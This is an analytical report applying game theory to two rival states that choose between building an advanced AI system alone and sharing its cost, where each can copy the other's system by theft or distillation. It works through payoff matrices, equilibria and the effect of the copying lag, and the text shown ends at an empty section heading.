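# Building Alone or Sharing the Cost: A Game-Theoretic Model of Two States in an AI Race Where Each Can Steal the Other's Systems

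## The two states, the system they want and the ways to copy it

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Strategists have applied it to arms races since the early Cold War, and researchers have applied it to the competition to build advanced AI for a little over a decade. In this game, two rival states each want a next-generation system, which is an AI system that is clearly more capable than any either state now has and is costly to develop. A state can build alone (escalate), paying the whole development cost and keeping the system to itself as long as it can. It can also share (coordinate), in which case each state pays half the cost of one project and both receive the system at once. Because theft is possible, a state can instead wait and copy, paying nothing towards development and stealing whatever the other builds.

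Suppose that the United States is about to spend tens of billions of dollars on such a system, with China as its rival. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, were at or just below level 3 of 5 on a security scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is right, the money may buy a lead of some months, after which both countries have the system and only one has paid for it. The question is then whether the United States should still build the system, let China build it first, or share the cost with China from the start. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible American race to superintelligence, argues that America's adversaries may keep pace with such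 a project if espionage is possible, and that the project may provoke them to attack if it is not.

A lot therefore hangs on the copying lag, L: the time between one state having the system and its rival having a working copy.

### What the money buys

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some of this spending serves paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated from the company's share prospectus that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use.

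Most of the computing bill pays for finding out what works, and surprisingly little of this money goes into the training run that produces the finished model. Estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* put the most expensive single run so far at some hundreds of millions of dollars. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers and finds that final runs took 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, which is also Chinese. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies with wide error bars are thin evidence, but the companies are very different and the pattern holds in all of them.

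All this produces a file of model weights, the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the AI model on suitable hardware. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* recounts long-standing Western accusations that China took designs for the American F-35 fighter, but a state with the drawings still needs the alloys, the engine plants and the people who know how to run them. Much the same is true of a factory. Software is different. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, repeats a point from Allen and Chan (2017) that a thief who takes the code of a cyberweapon has taken the weapon itself.

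An AI system is closer to the cyberweapon than to the aircraft, but it needs a great many chips to be of much use. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, so a Chinese copy of an American system would presumably do less work in a day than the original. A builder whose system is stolen this way still has it, but is no longer the only one who does.

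### Four routes to a copy

Stealing the weights is the most complete way to copy a system. The copier gets the whole system at once, at the quality the builder reached. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes RAND researchers who point out that the attacker can then exploit the model for its own ends. But the copier does not learn, at least not directly, how to build the next system.

A state that steals methods, such as the training recipe or knowledge of which experiments failed, still needs the chips and the months to train a system itself. On OpenAI's ratio for 2024, the theft would save about nine tenths of the computing cost if the stolen knowledge replaced all of the exploration, which it probably wouldn't. Even so, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that operations less ambitious than stealing weights can erase a substantial part of a leading developer's lead.

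Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of another, which copies part of its ability without access to its weights. It is a standard and legitimate research technique, and the dispute is over using it on a competitor's model without permission. In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns to do this, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Three American security agencies issued an advisory in September that named six Chinese companies and, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, estimated that billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) had been taken. Because distillation requires a model's outputs, a state could largely prevent it by letting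 no outsider query its system, but it would also give up any income from selling access.

The last way to copy a system is independent reinvention, which involves no theft. Denain and Wu list publications and rumours among the ways a follower catches up, along with the knowledge that a system is possible, which tells the follower's researchers where to look. Even if the builder guarded its weights perfectly, its rival would eventually build the system too. The copying lag therefore can't be longer than the time the rival would need on its own, given that it knows the system is possible.

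How long a route takes and what it costs matter more in the game than which route a rival uses. A state with several routes available will weigh getting a copy sooner against getting it more cheaply, and a builder that blocks one route may only cause its rival to use another.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one state, counting everything that state cares about, such as money, security and prestige. A state's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff against a particular choice by the rival. A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best response to everything the rival might do. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither state gains by changing its own choice alone, though the outcome may be bad for both.

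The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In its usual story the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. With the two states in place of the suspects, and State 1's payoff first in each cell, it might look like this:

| | State 2 shares | State 2 builds alone |
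|---|---|---|
| State 1 shares | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State 1 builds alone | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State 2 shares, State 1 gets 3 by sharing and 4 by building alone. If State 2 builds alone, State 1 gets 1 by sharing, because it held back for a joint project that never happened, and 2 by building alone. Building alone is therefore dominant for State 1, and the same reasoning holds for State 2. Both build alone and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get by sharing. A promise to share doesn't help by itself, since each state gains by breaking it.

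Now let the 3 and the 4 change places, so that a state likes a working joint project better than a lead over its rival:

| | State 2 shares | State 2 builds alone |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 shares | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| State 1 builds alone | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, after the story of hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The best response to sharing is now to share, and the best response to building alone is still to build alone, so both matching pairs are equilibria. Which one the states reach depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose State 1 thinks State 2 will share with probability q. Its average payoff is then 4q + 1(1 − q) from sharing and 3q + 2(1 − q) from building alone. Sharing is better only if q is above one half, so a state that prefers the joint project will still build alone if it thinks its rival is more likely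 than not to do so.

A fairly small change in the stakes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, or the reverse. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of development. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first, but if either country accelerates, both suffer a loss from the added danger. Suppose, purely for illustration, that coming first is worth 6 more than coming second, and that a country at the normal pace has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating rival, while two countries at the same pace have a 50% chance each. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of coming first by 30 percentage points, whatever the rival does, which is worth 1.8 (30% of 6). If the loss to each country is below 1.8, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If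 it is above 1.8, they are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

A situation's payoffs determine which game it is, so one should be a little wary of matching games to topics. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in situations like these, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma is a reasonable first guess for a race whose payoffs have not yet been examined.

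Chicken, the remaining game, takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. In the present setting the choice is between building and waiting to copy:

| | State 2 builds | State 2 waits to copy |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 builds | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| State 1 waits to copy | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

A builder gets 2 here whether or not its rival copies. A copier gets the same system for less and ends up with 3, and if both wait there is nothing to copy. The best response to a builder is to wait, and the best response to a rival who waits is to build. There are two equilibria in which the states do opposite things, and each state would rather be in the one where the other pays. (In the drivers' version the one who swerves alone also does worse than if both had swerved, and a strict game theorist might keep the name for that case. The pattern of equilibria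 is the same.)

Chicken also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each state chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If State 2 builds with probability p, State 1 gets 2 by building and 3p on average by waiting, and the two are equal when p is two thirds. When both states build with that probability, neither can gain by changing its strategy. But each waits one time in three, so one time in nine both wait, and neither builds a system that both wanted and either could have built at a profit. Governments don't make decisions like this at random, so the probabilities are more naturally read as describing how unsure each government is about what the other will do.

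### Where the parts of the model come from

Abraham and colleagues trace the trap in the first table to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on how countries lock themselves into outcomes that none can escape on its own, and to Robert Jervis's 1978 work on the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own safety alarms the others. Economic models of patent races add a prize for coming first and a follower who may give up when too far behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites two standard works on these races, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* and *A Dynamic Game of R and D*. No court will enforce a patent between rival great powers, so the relevant variants here are those in which rivals can imitate. The AI race model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016. Its teams trade safety for speed,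 and each has a degree of "enmity", a number for how much it minds another team's success. A loss from being the state without the system is similar to this number.

In that model, every team is already racing and no team can copy another. Abraham and colleagues let countries choose their pace, but they acknowledge leaving out second-mover advantage, which is a laggard's gain from the leader's efforts. Theft is one way to get that advantage. Abraham and colleagues call it plausible and significant, and say it would change the game.

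### Simplifications

The game treats each state as a single actor, but neither country is one. In the September advisory, the American agencies wrote that the Chinese companies had probably acted with their government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), but awareness does not mean that the government ordered them to act. On the American side, private companies decide whom to sell access to, and those sales make distillation possible. A government that built its own system could choose not to sell access, so by treating the state as the builder, the game may overstate how tightly a builder can hold on to its system.

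The model also includes only two states. A third could copy systems too, or pay for part of a joint project, and either would change the calculations.

Finally, both states face the same payoffs. This assumption was weaker until recently, because most Chinese developers gave away the weights of their best models, so China had little to guard. That is changing. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that the Commerce Ministry has drafted export limits that could cover models it deems "world-leading". The gap in computing power is harder to dismiss, because the state with more chips gets more out of any system, built or stolen. Equal payoffs simplify the arithmetic, but they make it impossible to tell from the game which state would build and which would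 copy.

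## The game without theft: why each state builds alone

Suppose for now that neither state can steal anything, so a state that builds the system alone keeps it to itself for its whole useful life. Four quantities determine the payoffs. Having the system is worth *V* to a state, and developing it costs *c*. A state gains an additional *a* if it is the only owner, and loses *b* if only the other state has the system. The example used below sets *V* = 10, *c* = 4, *a* = 6 and *b* = 4. These numbers are illustrative and have not been calibrated.

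If both states share, each pays half the cost and gets the system, for a payoff of V − c/2, or 8. If both build alone, each pays the full cost for a system that its rival also has, for a payoff of V − c, or 6. Together they pay 8 for a system that costs 4 to develop.

That leaves the case where State 1 builds alone although State 2 was willing to share. The joint project never starts. State 1 gets V + a − c, or 12. State 2 has spent nothing and has no system, so its payoff is −b, or −4. The whole game is:

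| | State 2 shares | State 2 builds alone |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 shares | 8, 8 | −4, 12 |
| State 1 builds alone | 12, −4 | 6, 6 |

State 1 gets 12 by building alone and 8 by sharing if its rival shares. If its rival builds alone, State 1 gets 6 by also building alone and −4 by holding out for a joint project. Building alone is therefore the dominant strategy for both states, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 6 when both could have had 8. The lone builder's 12 comes largely from the other state's loss, since the two payoffs add up to 16 when both share, 12 when both build alone and only 8 when one builds and the other goes without.

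### What the dilemma depends on

If the other state is willing to share, building alone is better when V + a − c > V − c/2, which simplifies to a > c/2. The system's value, V, cancels out, so the temptation to leave a joint project depends only on whether having the system alone is worth more than half the development cost. Here a is 6 and c/2 is 2, so the condition holds easily.

The loss b also drops out, so it doesn't affect whether this game is a prisoner's dilemma. This is more surprising, because public arguments for racing rely heavily on the fear of being the country without the system. Building alone would still be dominant if b were zero, and the game would be a stag hunt if a were below 2, however large b was.

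A larger b raises the amount of trust that a stag hunt requires. Suppose a is only 1, so that a lone builder gets 7 and sharing is the best response to sharing. If State 1 thinks that State 2 will share with probability q, it expects 8q − 4(1 − q) from sharing and 7q + 6(1 − q) from building alone. Sharing is better only if q is above 10/11, or about 91%. With b at zero, the threshold would be about 86%. Both thresholds are very high, mostly because a state that tries to share while the other builds alone also ends up without the system.

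The payoffs of 12 and −4 also assume that State 2 does nothing in response for the whole life of the system. If State 2 could see at once what State 1 was doing and finish its own system at the same time, State 1 would get 6 instead of 12, which is less than the 8 it gave up by building alone. The dilemma therefore depends on sole possession lasting, and anything that shortens it, including theft, weakens the temptation to build alone.

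*Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a similar result for two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a system, a longer hidden period lets the firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. This makes breaking a shared restraint more attractive.

### Published relatives of the game

No published model appears to give two states exactly this choice between paying for a whole system and paying for half of a joint one. The matrix above combines parts of several models, and most of the parts are older than the AI race.

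The game's payoffs resemble those in *Research Joint Ventures* (2022), an economic study of competing and cooperating firms. That model has separate profits for a firm that innovates alone, for two firms that both have the innovation, and for a firm whose rival alone has it. One variant adds a probability that a firm without the innovation gets access to its rival's, which is a rough counterpart of theft. Economists have also studied rivals who develop something together and then compete in using it. *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (2019) traces this idea to work by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, in which firms maximise their joint profit at the research stage and then compete in the market.

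*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a similar lone builder. The first player to deploy pays a sunk development cost and takes almost all the value, leaving the follower with close to none. The payoff matrix here is a little harsher, since the state without the system ends up worse off than if neither state had built it.

Models of the AI race usually leave out either a joint project or its cost. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, development has no direct cost, so two firms would save nothing by pooling their work. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft on technology races, lets two players share knowledge in each period but gives them no common budget. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In that model, mutual cooperation brings the most economic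 growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) probably comes closest, although its players are AI companies. They can work jointly and pool computing power, and they divide the extra value equally. But first they have to spend money finding a partner, agreeing on who owns what and setting up ways to check on each other. The paper concludes that direct cooperation doesn't currently pay.

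The matrix above leaves out such costs. Each state's payoff is only 2 higher when both share than when both build alone. If setting up the joint project cost each state more than 2, both would rather build alone even if they could trust each other completely, and the game would no longer be a dilemma.

### RAND's version

Abraham and colleagues at RAND built the best-known closely related model. In it, exactly one of two countries develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. That country receives a payoff of A. The other receives a smaller payoff, B, which is still positive because a latecomer also benefits from using the technology. Both countries suffer a loss if either accelerates. Abraham and colleagues call this loss c, but this report calls it h to distinguish it from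 the development cost.

Let x be the chance that a country at the normal, or baseline, pace beats an accelerating rival, with x below one half. Two countries at the baseline pace have equal chances, so each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − h. It gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > h.

This generalizes the earlier comparison, where x was 20%, A − B was 6 and the dividing line between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt was 1.8. If the rival has already accelerated, h applies either way, so accelerating is always the better response.

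In both models, a state weighs the reward for breaking away from a cooperative rival against the benefit of cooperating. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, that benefit is avoiding danger, and in the sharing game it is saving half the development cost. The models differ more in what cooperation means. Cooperating states in the RAND model still race, only more slowly, and one of them still loses. No outcome gives both states the system at once, so the model has no equivalent of the sharing game's 8, 8 cell.

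Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. In each round where AGI doesn't arrive, the countries collect some interim return on their investment. Suppose the reward for accelerating exceeds the danger by 0.8 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round. If the countries fix their pace at the start, the baseline pace is stable when its interim return per round is at least 0.09 (0.8 × 0.1/0.9) higher than the return from accelerating against a slower rival. That difference is small, but it has to favor the baseline pace, and one would normally expect the faster country to earn more before AGI arrives.

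If the countries can instead punish a breach by both accelerating permanently, the requirement is much weaker. As long as AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any one round, mutual restraint only needs a higher payoff per round than mutual acceleration.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

Some writers think the label is wrong. *The Manhattan Trap* calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, arguing that it carries a real risk of war, an AI system nobody controls, or upheaval at home. If so, the United States and China would each prefer that neither builds it.

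Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from a disaster, and p the chance that building ends in disaster. If your rival has held back, building is better than holding back only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, so p must be below W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough to make holding back a best response to a rival that has done the same. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The harm from losing the race doesn't matter here, because a rival that has held back can't win it.

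This seems right for the choice between building and not building. Sharing is a different kind of cooperation, because both states still end up with the system and its dangers. Any danger that is the same however the system is built cancels out of the comparison, as V did. Only the extra danger of building alone counts, and it would have to harm a state by more than 4 to close the gap between 12 and 8. Two hurried national programmes might well be that much more dangerous than one joint programme, but this needs a separate argument.

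The behavior of states and companies can't show which game they are in. In response to the observation that everyone is racing, the research group AI Impacts imagines a tournament where people play chess although all the prizes are for checkers. The players' moves show which game they think they are in, but they could be mistaken. Mutual building is also an equilibrium of both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, so two states that both built alone would look the same in either game.

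### Near-equal rivals

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue against racing without relying on accidents. They see a reason to cooperate in the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a model that matched an American one, which many people took as a reason for the United States to race harder. They imagine a ten-mile footrace where the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at mile zero, may as well run, but two runners who start level should agree to call off the race.

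To add this to the example, suppose that when both states build, the first to finish keeps the system to itself for its whole life, and the other gets nothing for what it spent. The winner gets 12, as before, and the loser gets −b − c, or −8. A state with a chance w of winning then expects 12w − 8(1 − w), or 20w − 8. At even odds this is 2, compared with 8 from sharing. A state would prefer the race only if its chance of winning were above 80%, and a risk-averse state, which prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average, would need a higher chance still.

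Even a clear leader might therefore join. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about an AI treaty: a state with an 80% chance of winning may still gain from joining, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks disaster is. (The figure is again 80% by coincidence.) The paper adds that the state behind can offer concessions. In the example, a leader with a 90% chance of winning expects 10 from racing, the same as it would get from a joint project that cost it nothing. Its rival could pay the whole cost and still get 6, compared with an average of −6 from racing at 10% odds.

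The parity argument gives both states a good reason to want an agreement, but it is less clear that it gives them a reason to keep one. In the original matrix, a joint laboratory was already better than a mutual race, by 8 to 6, yet the states built alone because a state could get 12 by building while its partner waited. The footrace comparison leaves out this temptation, because once the runners have called off the race, nobody can win $50 million by quietly running the course alone.

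*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, reaches nearly the opposite result about parity. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Cutting corners on safety is most tempting when the states are close together, because a small gain in speed can then decide who wins. Racing therefore tends to be the only stable outcome in a close race, unless both states think a catastrophe would be very harmful.

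The two results are compatible. Close rivals have the most to gain from an agreement, as Goldstein and Salib argue, but each also has a lot to gain by breaking it. Which matters more depends largely on whether the other state would detect a breach in time. If it detects the breach early, the state that broke the agreement has only a head start in a race, and in the example that head start must give it a better than 80% chance of winning for the breach to be worthwhile. A near-equal rival can probably keep the chance below that level if it notices quickly, but perhaps not if it notices a year later.

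Goldstein and Salib expect each country to worry that the other is racing in secret, and they want both to be open about their best models, though not about every model. Their example is New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear arsenals until it broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. They think the most powerful AI systems will also need large industrial sites that are hard to hide.

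Their further argument is weaker. Some races have "momentum", meaning each step ahead is worth more than the one before. For example, a system that is 5% better might capture 5% more of the world economy, and one that is 10% better might capture 20% more. Goldstein and Salib say that near a tie, the first steps earn the least and the rival can match them. But a state that looks ahead would value the first steps for the later ones they lead to. And two states that keep matching each other's spending are in the 6, 6 cell, the outcome predicted by the prisoner's dilemma.

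The premise is also open to doubt. Goldstein and Salib themselves weren't convinced in 2025 that China had drawn level, and the large American advantage in computing power suggests that it still hasn't. At the odds in the example, though, the states would have to be very unequal before the leader would refuse a joint project whatever the terms.

### What sharing would mean

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two countries would control it equally and take equal shares of the profits as tax revenue. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study of games in which people played out an AI race, mentions the Large Hadron Collider and the International Space Station as templates for an international AI project. Neither closely matches an AI project. Physicists publish what the collider finds, and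 no partner loses when the others read it. In the study's games, by contrast, stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the players' most common moves.

In the matrix, each state pays half the cost. Cash is easy to split, but much of each contribution would probably be chips, electricity and researchers, and the two governments would have to agree on what each of these was worth. Equal control also has drawbacks, since each side could block the other on when to train a new system or whether one was safe to release, and a state that lost patience could leave and build alone.

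A penalty of more than 4 for building alone would make sharing a state's best response when its rival shares, turning the game into a stag hunt. Making sharing dominant would take a penalty of more than 10, because a state whose rival builds alone gains 10 by building alone too. Forfeiting a deposit equal to half the development cost would be too small a penalty, because it would reduce the lone builder's payoff only from 12 to 10, which is still more than the 8 it would get by sharing.

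*The Manhattan Trap* expresses doubt that any realistic commitment between states could carry a penalty large enough to make cooperation the dominant strategy when they believe their survival is at stake. But a smaller penalty that only turned the game into a stag hunt would still be worth having.

The two states must also decide who holds the weights. Goldstein and Salib want the laboratory to deliver the most powerful systems to both countries at the same time, so that the balance of power doesn't suddenly shift. The payoffs in the matrix rest on the same assumption, since both states receive the full V. But a state with its own copy can use it however it likes, including to speed up a secret project.

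The alternative is to keep the weights inside the laboratory and give each government access to the system without a copy. This makes the system harder for a partner to steal, but a government may not want to run its most secret work on a machine that its rival helps to control. If access alone were worth less than 8 to each state, compared with 10 for its own copy, sharing would bring each less than 6 after costs, and both would prefer to build alone.

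## How the copying delay changes the equilibrium

The lone builder's payoff of 12 was based on the assumption that nobody could copy its system. If theft is possible, the payoffs depend on how much of the system's useful life has passed when the thief gets a working copy.

A new system is worth more per month than an old one, because better systems gradually overtake it. Suppose it goes out of date at a yearly rate ρ, so that after t years it is e^(−ρt) times as useful as when it was new. If the copying lag is L years, the part of the system's lifetime value that falls before the copy arrives is

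λ = 1 − e^(−ρL).

With an illustrative ρ of 1, the exclusive share λ is 0.39 for a lag of six months, 0.63 for a year and 0.86 for two years. λ depends only on the product of ρ and L, so a six-month lag is worth as much to the builder as a year's lag in a field that moves half as fast.

### Payoffs with theft

If State 1 builds alone although State 2 was willing to share, State 1 has the system throughout and gets all of V, but it earns the extra gain a only for the exclusive share λ. Its payoff is V + λa − c. State 2 pays k to steal the system. It suffers the loss b until the copy arrives and has the system after that, so its payoff is (1 − λ)V − λb − k.

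The earlier example had V = 10, c = 4, a = 6 and b = 4. If stealing costs k = 0.5, the lone builder gets 6 + 6λ and the copier gets 9.5 − 14λ. The other two outcomes stay as they were, because when both states own the system neither has anything to steal:

| | State 2 shares | State 2 builds alone |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 shares | 8, 8 | 9.5 − 14λ, 6 + 6λ |
| State 1 builds alone | 6 + 6λ, 9.5 − 14λ | 6, 6 |

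"Shares" now means that a state offers to share and copies the system if its rival builds alone. The copier prefers stealing to going without if (1 − λ)(V + b) is greater than k, which in the example holds for any lag up to a little over three years.

If the copy arrives almost at once, the lone builder gets barely more than 6. It has paid 4 for a system that its rival also has, just as it would have if both had built.

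### Two conditions

Mutual sharing is an equilibrium if a state can't gain by leaving the joint project to build alone, so V − c/2 must be at least V + λa − c. This simplifies to

λa ≤ c/2.

A state that leaves the shared project pays an extra c/2 and gains λa, the value of being the only owner for a while. Without theft, it would pay the same extra c/2 but gain a, so theft reduces the gain from leaving.

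Mutual building is an equilibrium if a state can't gain by dropping its own programme and copying its rival's system. V − c must then be at least (1 − λ)V − λb − k, or

λ(V + b) + k ≥ c.

The state that drops out saves c. In return it pays k and, until the copy arrives, goes without V and suffers b.

In the example, mutual sharing is an equilibrium when λ is at most 1/3, and mutual building is one when λ is at least 0.25. With ρ at 1, those borders are lags of about 4.9 and 3.5 months. Since each condition can hold or fail independently, there are four possible games:

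| | Copying a builder is better: λ(V + b) + k < c | Building too is better: λ(V + b) + k ≥ c |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with a sharer is better: λa ≤ c/2 | Sharing dominant | Stag hunt |
| Building alone is better: λa > c/2 | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |

The example passes through three of them as the lag grows:

| λ | Lag if ρ = 1 | Lone builder | Copier | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 months | 6.6 | 8.1 | Sharing dominant |
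| 0.3 | 4.3 months | 7.8 | 5.3 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 8.3 months | 9 | 2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

At a λ of 0.1, sharing is the best response both to a rival that shares (8 against 6.6) and to a rival that builds (8.1 against 6). The copier's 8.1 is slightly more than the 8 from a joint project, which becomes a problem once a state can refuse to pay anything. At a λ of 0.5, the states are back in the prisoner's dilemma, but the temptation to build alone is much weaker than it was without theft. Building alone while the rival shares now yields 9, down from 12, compared with 8 from sharing.

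The loss from being the only state without the system, b, now helps determine which game the states are in, because it affects whether a state whose rival is building will wait and copy. If b were 14 instead of 4, mutual building would become an equilibrium at a lag of about 1.9 months instead of 3.5. But b still has no effect on whether a state would leave a joint project, so a larger b can turn a game where sharing is dominant into a stag hunt but can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has a parallel result in a model where the states choose between building and pausing. In that model too, making losing worse never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

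Higher development costs move both borders towards longer lags. If c rose from 4 to 6 and nothing else changed, sharing would be dominant up to a lag of about 6 months, and the prisoner's dilemma would begin only after 8.3 months. But ever more expensive systems won't necessarily push states into joint projects, because states presumably spend more on systems to make them more valuable, and the borders don't move if all five quantities double.

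### How much trust the stag hunt needs

When the copying delay is between 3.5 and 4.9 months, it is an equilibrium for both states to share and also for both to build alone. Suppose λ is 0.3 and State 1 thinks that State 2 will share with probability q. State 1's expected payoff is 8q + 5.3(1 − q) from sharing and 7.8q + 6(1 − q) from building alone. Sharing is better only if 0.2q is greater than 0.7(1 − q), so q must be above 7/9, or about 78%.

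The threshold is high because a state that offers to share and meets a builder loses 0.7, while a state that builds when its rival would have shared loses only 0.2. The threshold is still much lower than the 91% in the earlier stag hunt without theft, because a state whose offer to share fails can now steal the system its rival builds.

The threshold rises quickly with the copying lag, from about 24% at 3.6 months to 50% at 3.9 months and 92% at 4.6 months. A one-month increase in the lag, which a government might not even notice, takes the states from needing a little trust to needing near certainty.

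The game is a stag hunt only when the copying lag falls within a range of about six weeks, and I doubt any intelligence agency could estimate a rival's lag that precisely. Two states could therefore disagree about which game they are in. Suppose State 1 believes the lag is three months, which would make sharing dominant for both, while State 2 believes it is six months, which would make building alone dominant for both. Each state then chooses correctly by its own estimate, so State 1 offers to share and State 2 builds alone.

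This stag hunt arises only because theft keeps a lead short and development costs money. Unlike the trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*, it doesn't depend on any danger from the AI system.

### When the states want to do opposite things

In the example, sharing is the dominant strategy when the copying delay is short. As the delay grows, the game becomes a stag hunt and then a prisoner's dilemma. If being the only owner is valuable enough, the intermediate game is chicken instead of a stag hunt. With the other values unchanged, the threshold is a = 8.

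Suppose a is 12 and λ is 0.2, a lag of about 2.7 months. The lone builder gets 10 + 2.4 − 4, or 8.4, and the copier gets 8 − 0.8 − 0.5, or 6.7:

| | State 2 shares | State 2 builds alone |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 shares | 8, 8 | 6.7, 8.4 |
| State 1 builds alone | 8.4, 6.7 | 6, 6 |

State 1 does better by building alone if State 2 is willing to share, and by copying if State 2 is building. The two pure-strategy equilibria therefore have one builder and one copier. When a is 12, this happens at copying lags between about 2.2 and 3.5 months. Sole possession is then valuable enough to break up a joint project, and the copy arrives soon enough that a second full programme would waste money.

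In the introductory version of chicken, the copier did better than the builder, so each state wanted the other to build. Here the builder does better, so each state wants to be the one that builds. A state can secure that role by convincing its rival that it will build whatever happens, for example by spending heavily and visibly before talks on a joint project begin. *GT-HarmBench* pairs chicken with brinkmanship, and this commitment is a fairly mild form of brinkmanship because the state that gives way still ends up with the system.

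If both states build, each gets a payoff of 6. In the mixed equilibrium, each builds with probability 4/11, so both build about 13% of the time. Each state's expected payoff is then about 7.5, less than the 8 it would have received from sharing.

### Similar maps in other models

In the model of racing and pausing by Roussel and colleagues, the value of a lead is the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1. The state that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. C is how bad it is to lose control of the system, relative to the value of a safe win.

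The formulas in the paper's appendix give the minimum C at which a state will keep to a mutual pause. For two equally capable states with little uncertainty about the technology and a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, that minimum is about 1.6 when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and about 0.8 when W is 0.7. Cutting the winner's advantage by 30% therefore halves the harm a catastrophe must do for a mutual pause to be stable.

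A shorter copying lag should work in much the same way. Before costs, the lone builder in the sharing game is ahead of the copier by λ(V + a + b), or 20λ in the example, so λ plays roughly the same role as W in Roussel and colleagues' model. They don't model theft. Their race ends when one state succeeds, and they list a race that continues beyond that point as a possible extension.

They also find four kinds of game, which they call worlds. Safe Harmony, where each state pauses whatever the other does, corresponds to dominant sharing. Trust is a stag hunt. Preemption, where both race, includes the prisoner's dilemma. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. This is a bit like chicken, but it requires one state to be ahead, whereas chicken in the sharing game arises between identical states.

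In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing is the two firms' only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. The sharing game changes in the same order as the lag gets shorter, although the states hold back because of the prospect of theft, while the firms hold back because of the danger.

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, easier copying would presumably raise the second mover's payoff, B, towards the first mover's, A. If it reduced A − B from 6 to 3 in the earlier example, the dividing line would fall from 1.8 to 0.9, and some prisoner's dilemmas would become stag hunts. But mutual acceleration would remain an equilibrium no matter how easy copying became. In the sharing game, by contrast, a short enough lag removes the race, because a state that stops building saves the development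 cost.

### How much a short lead is worth

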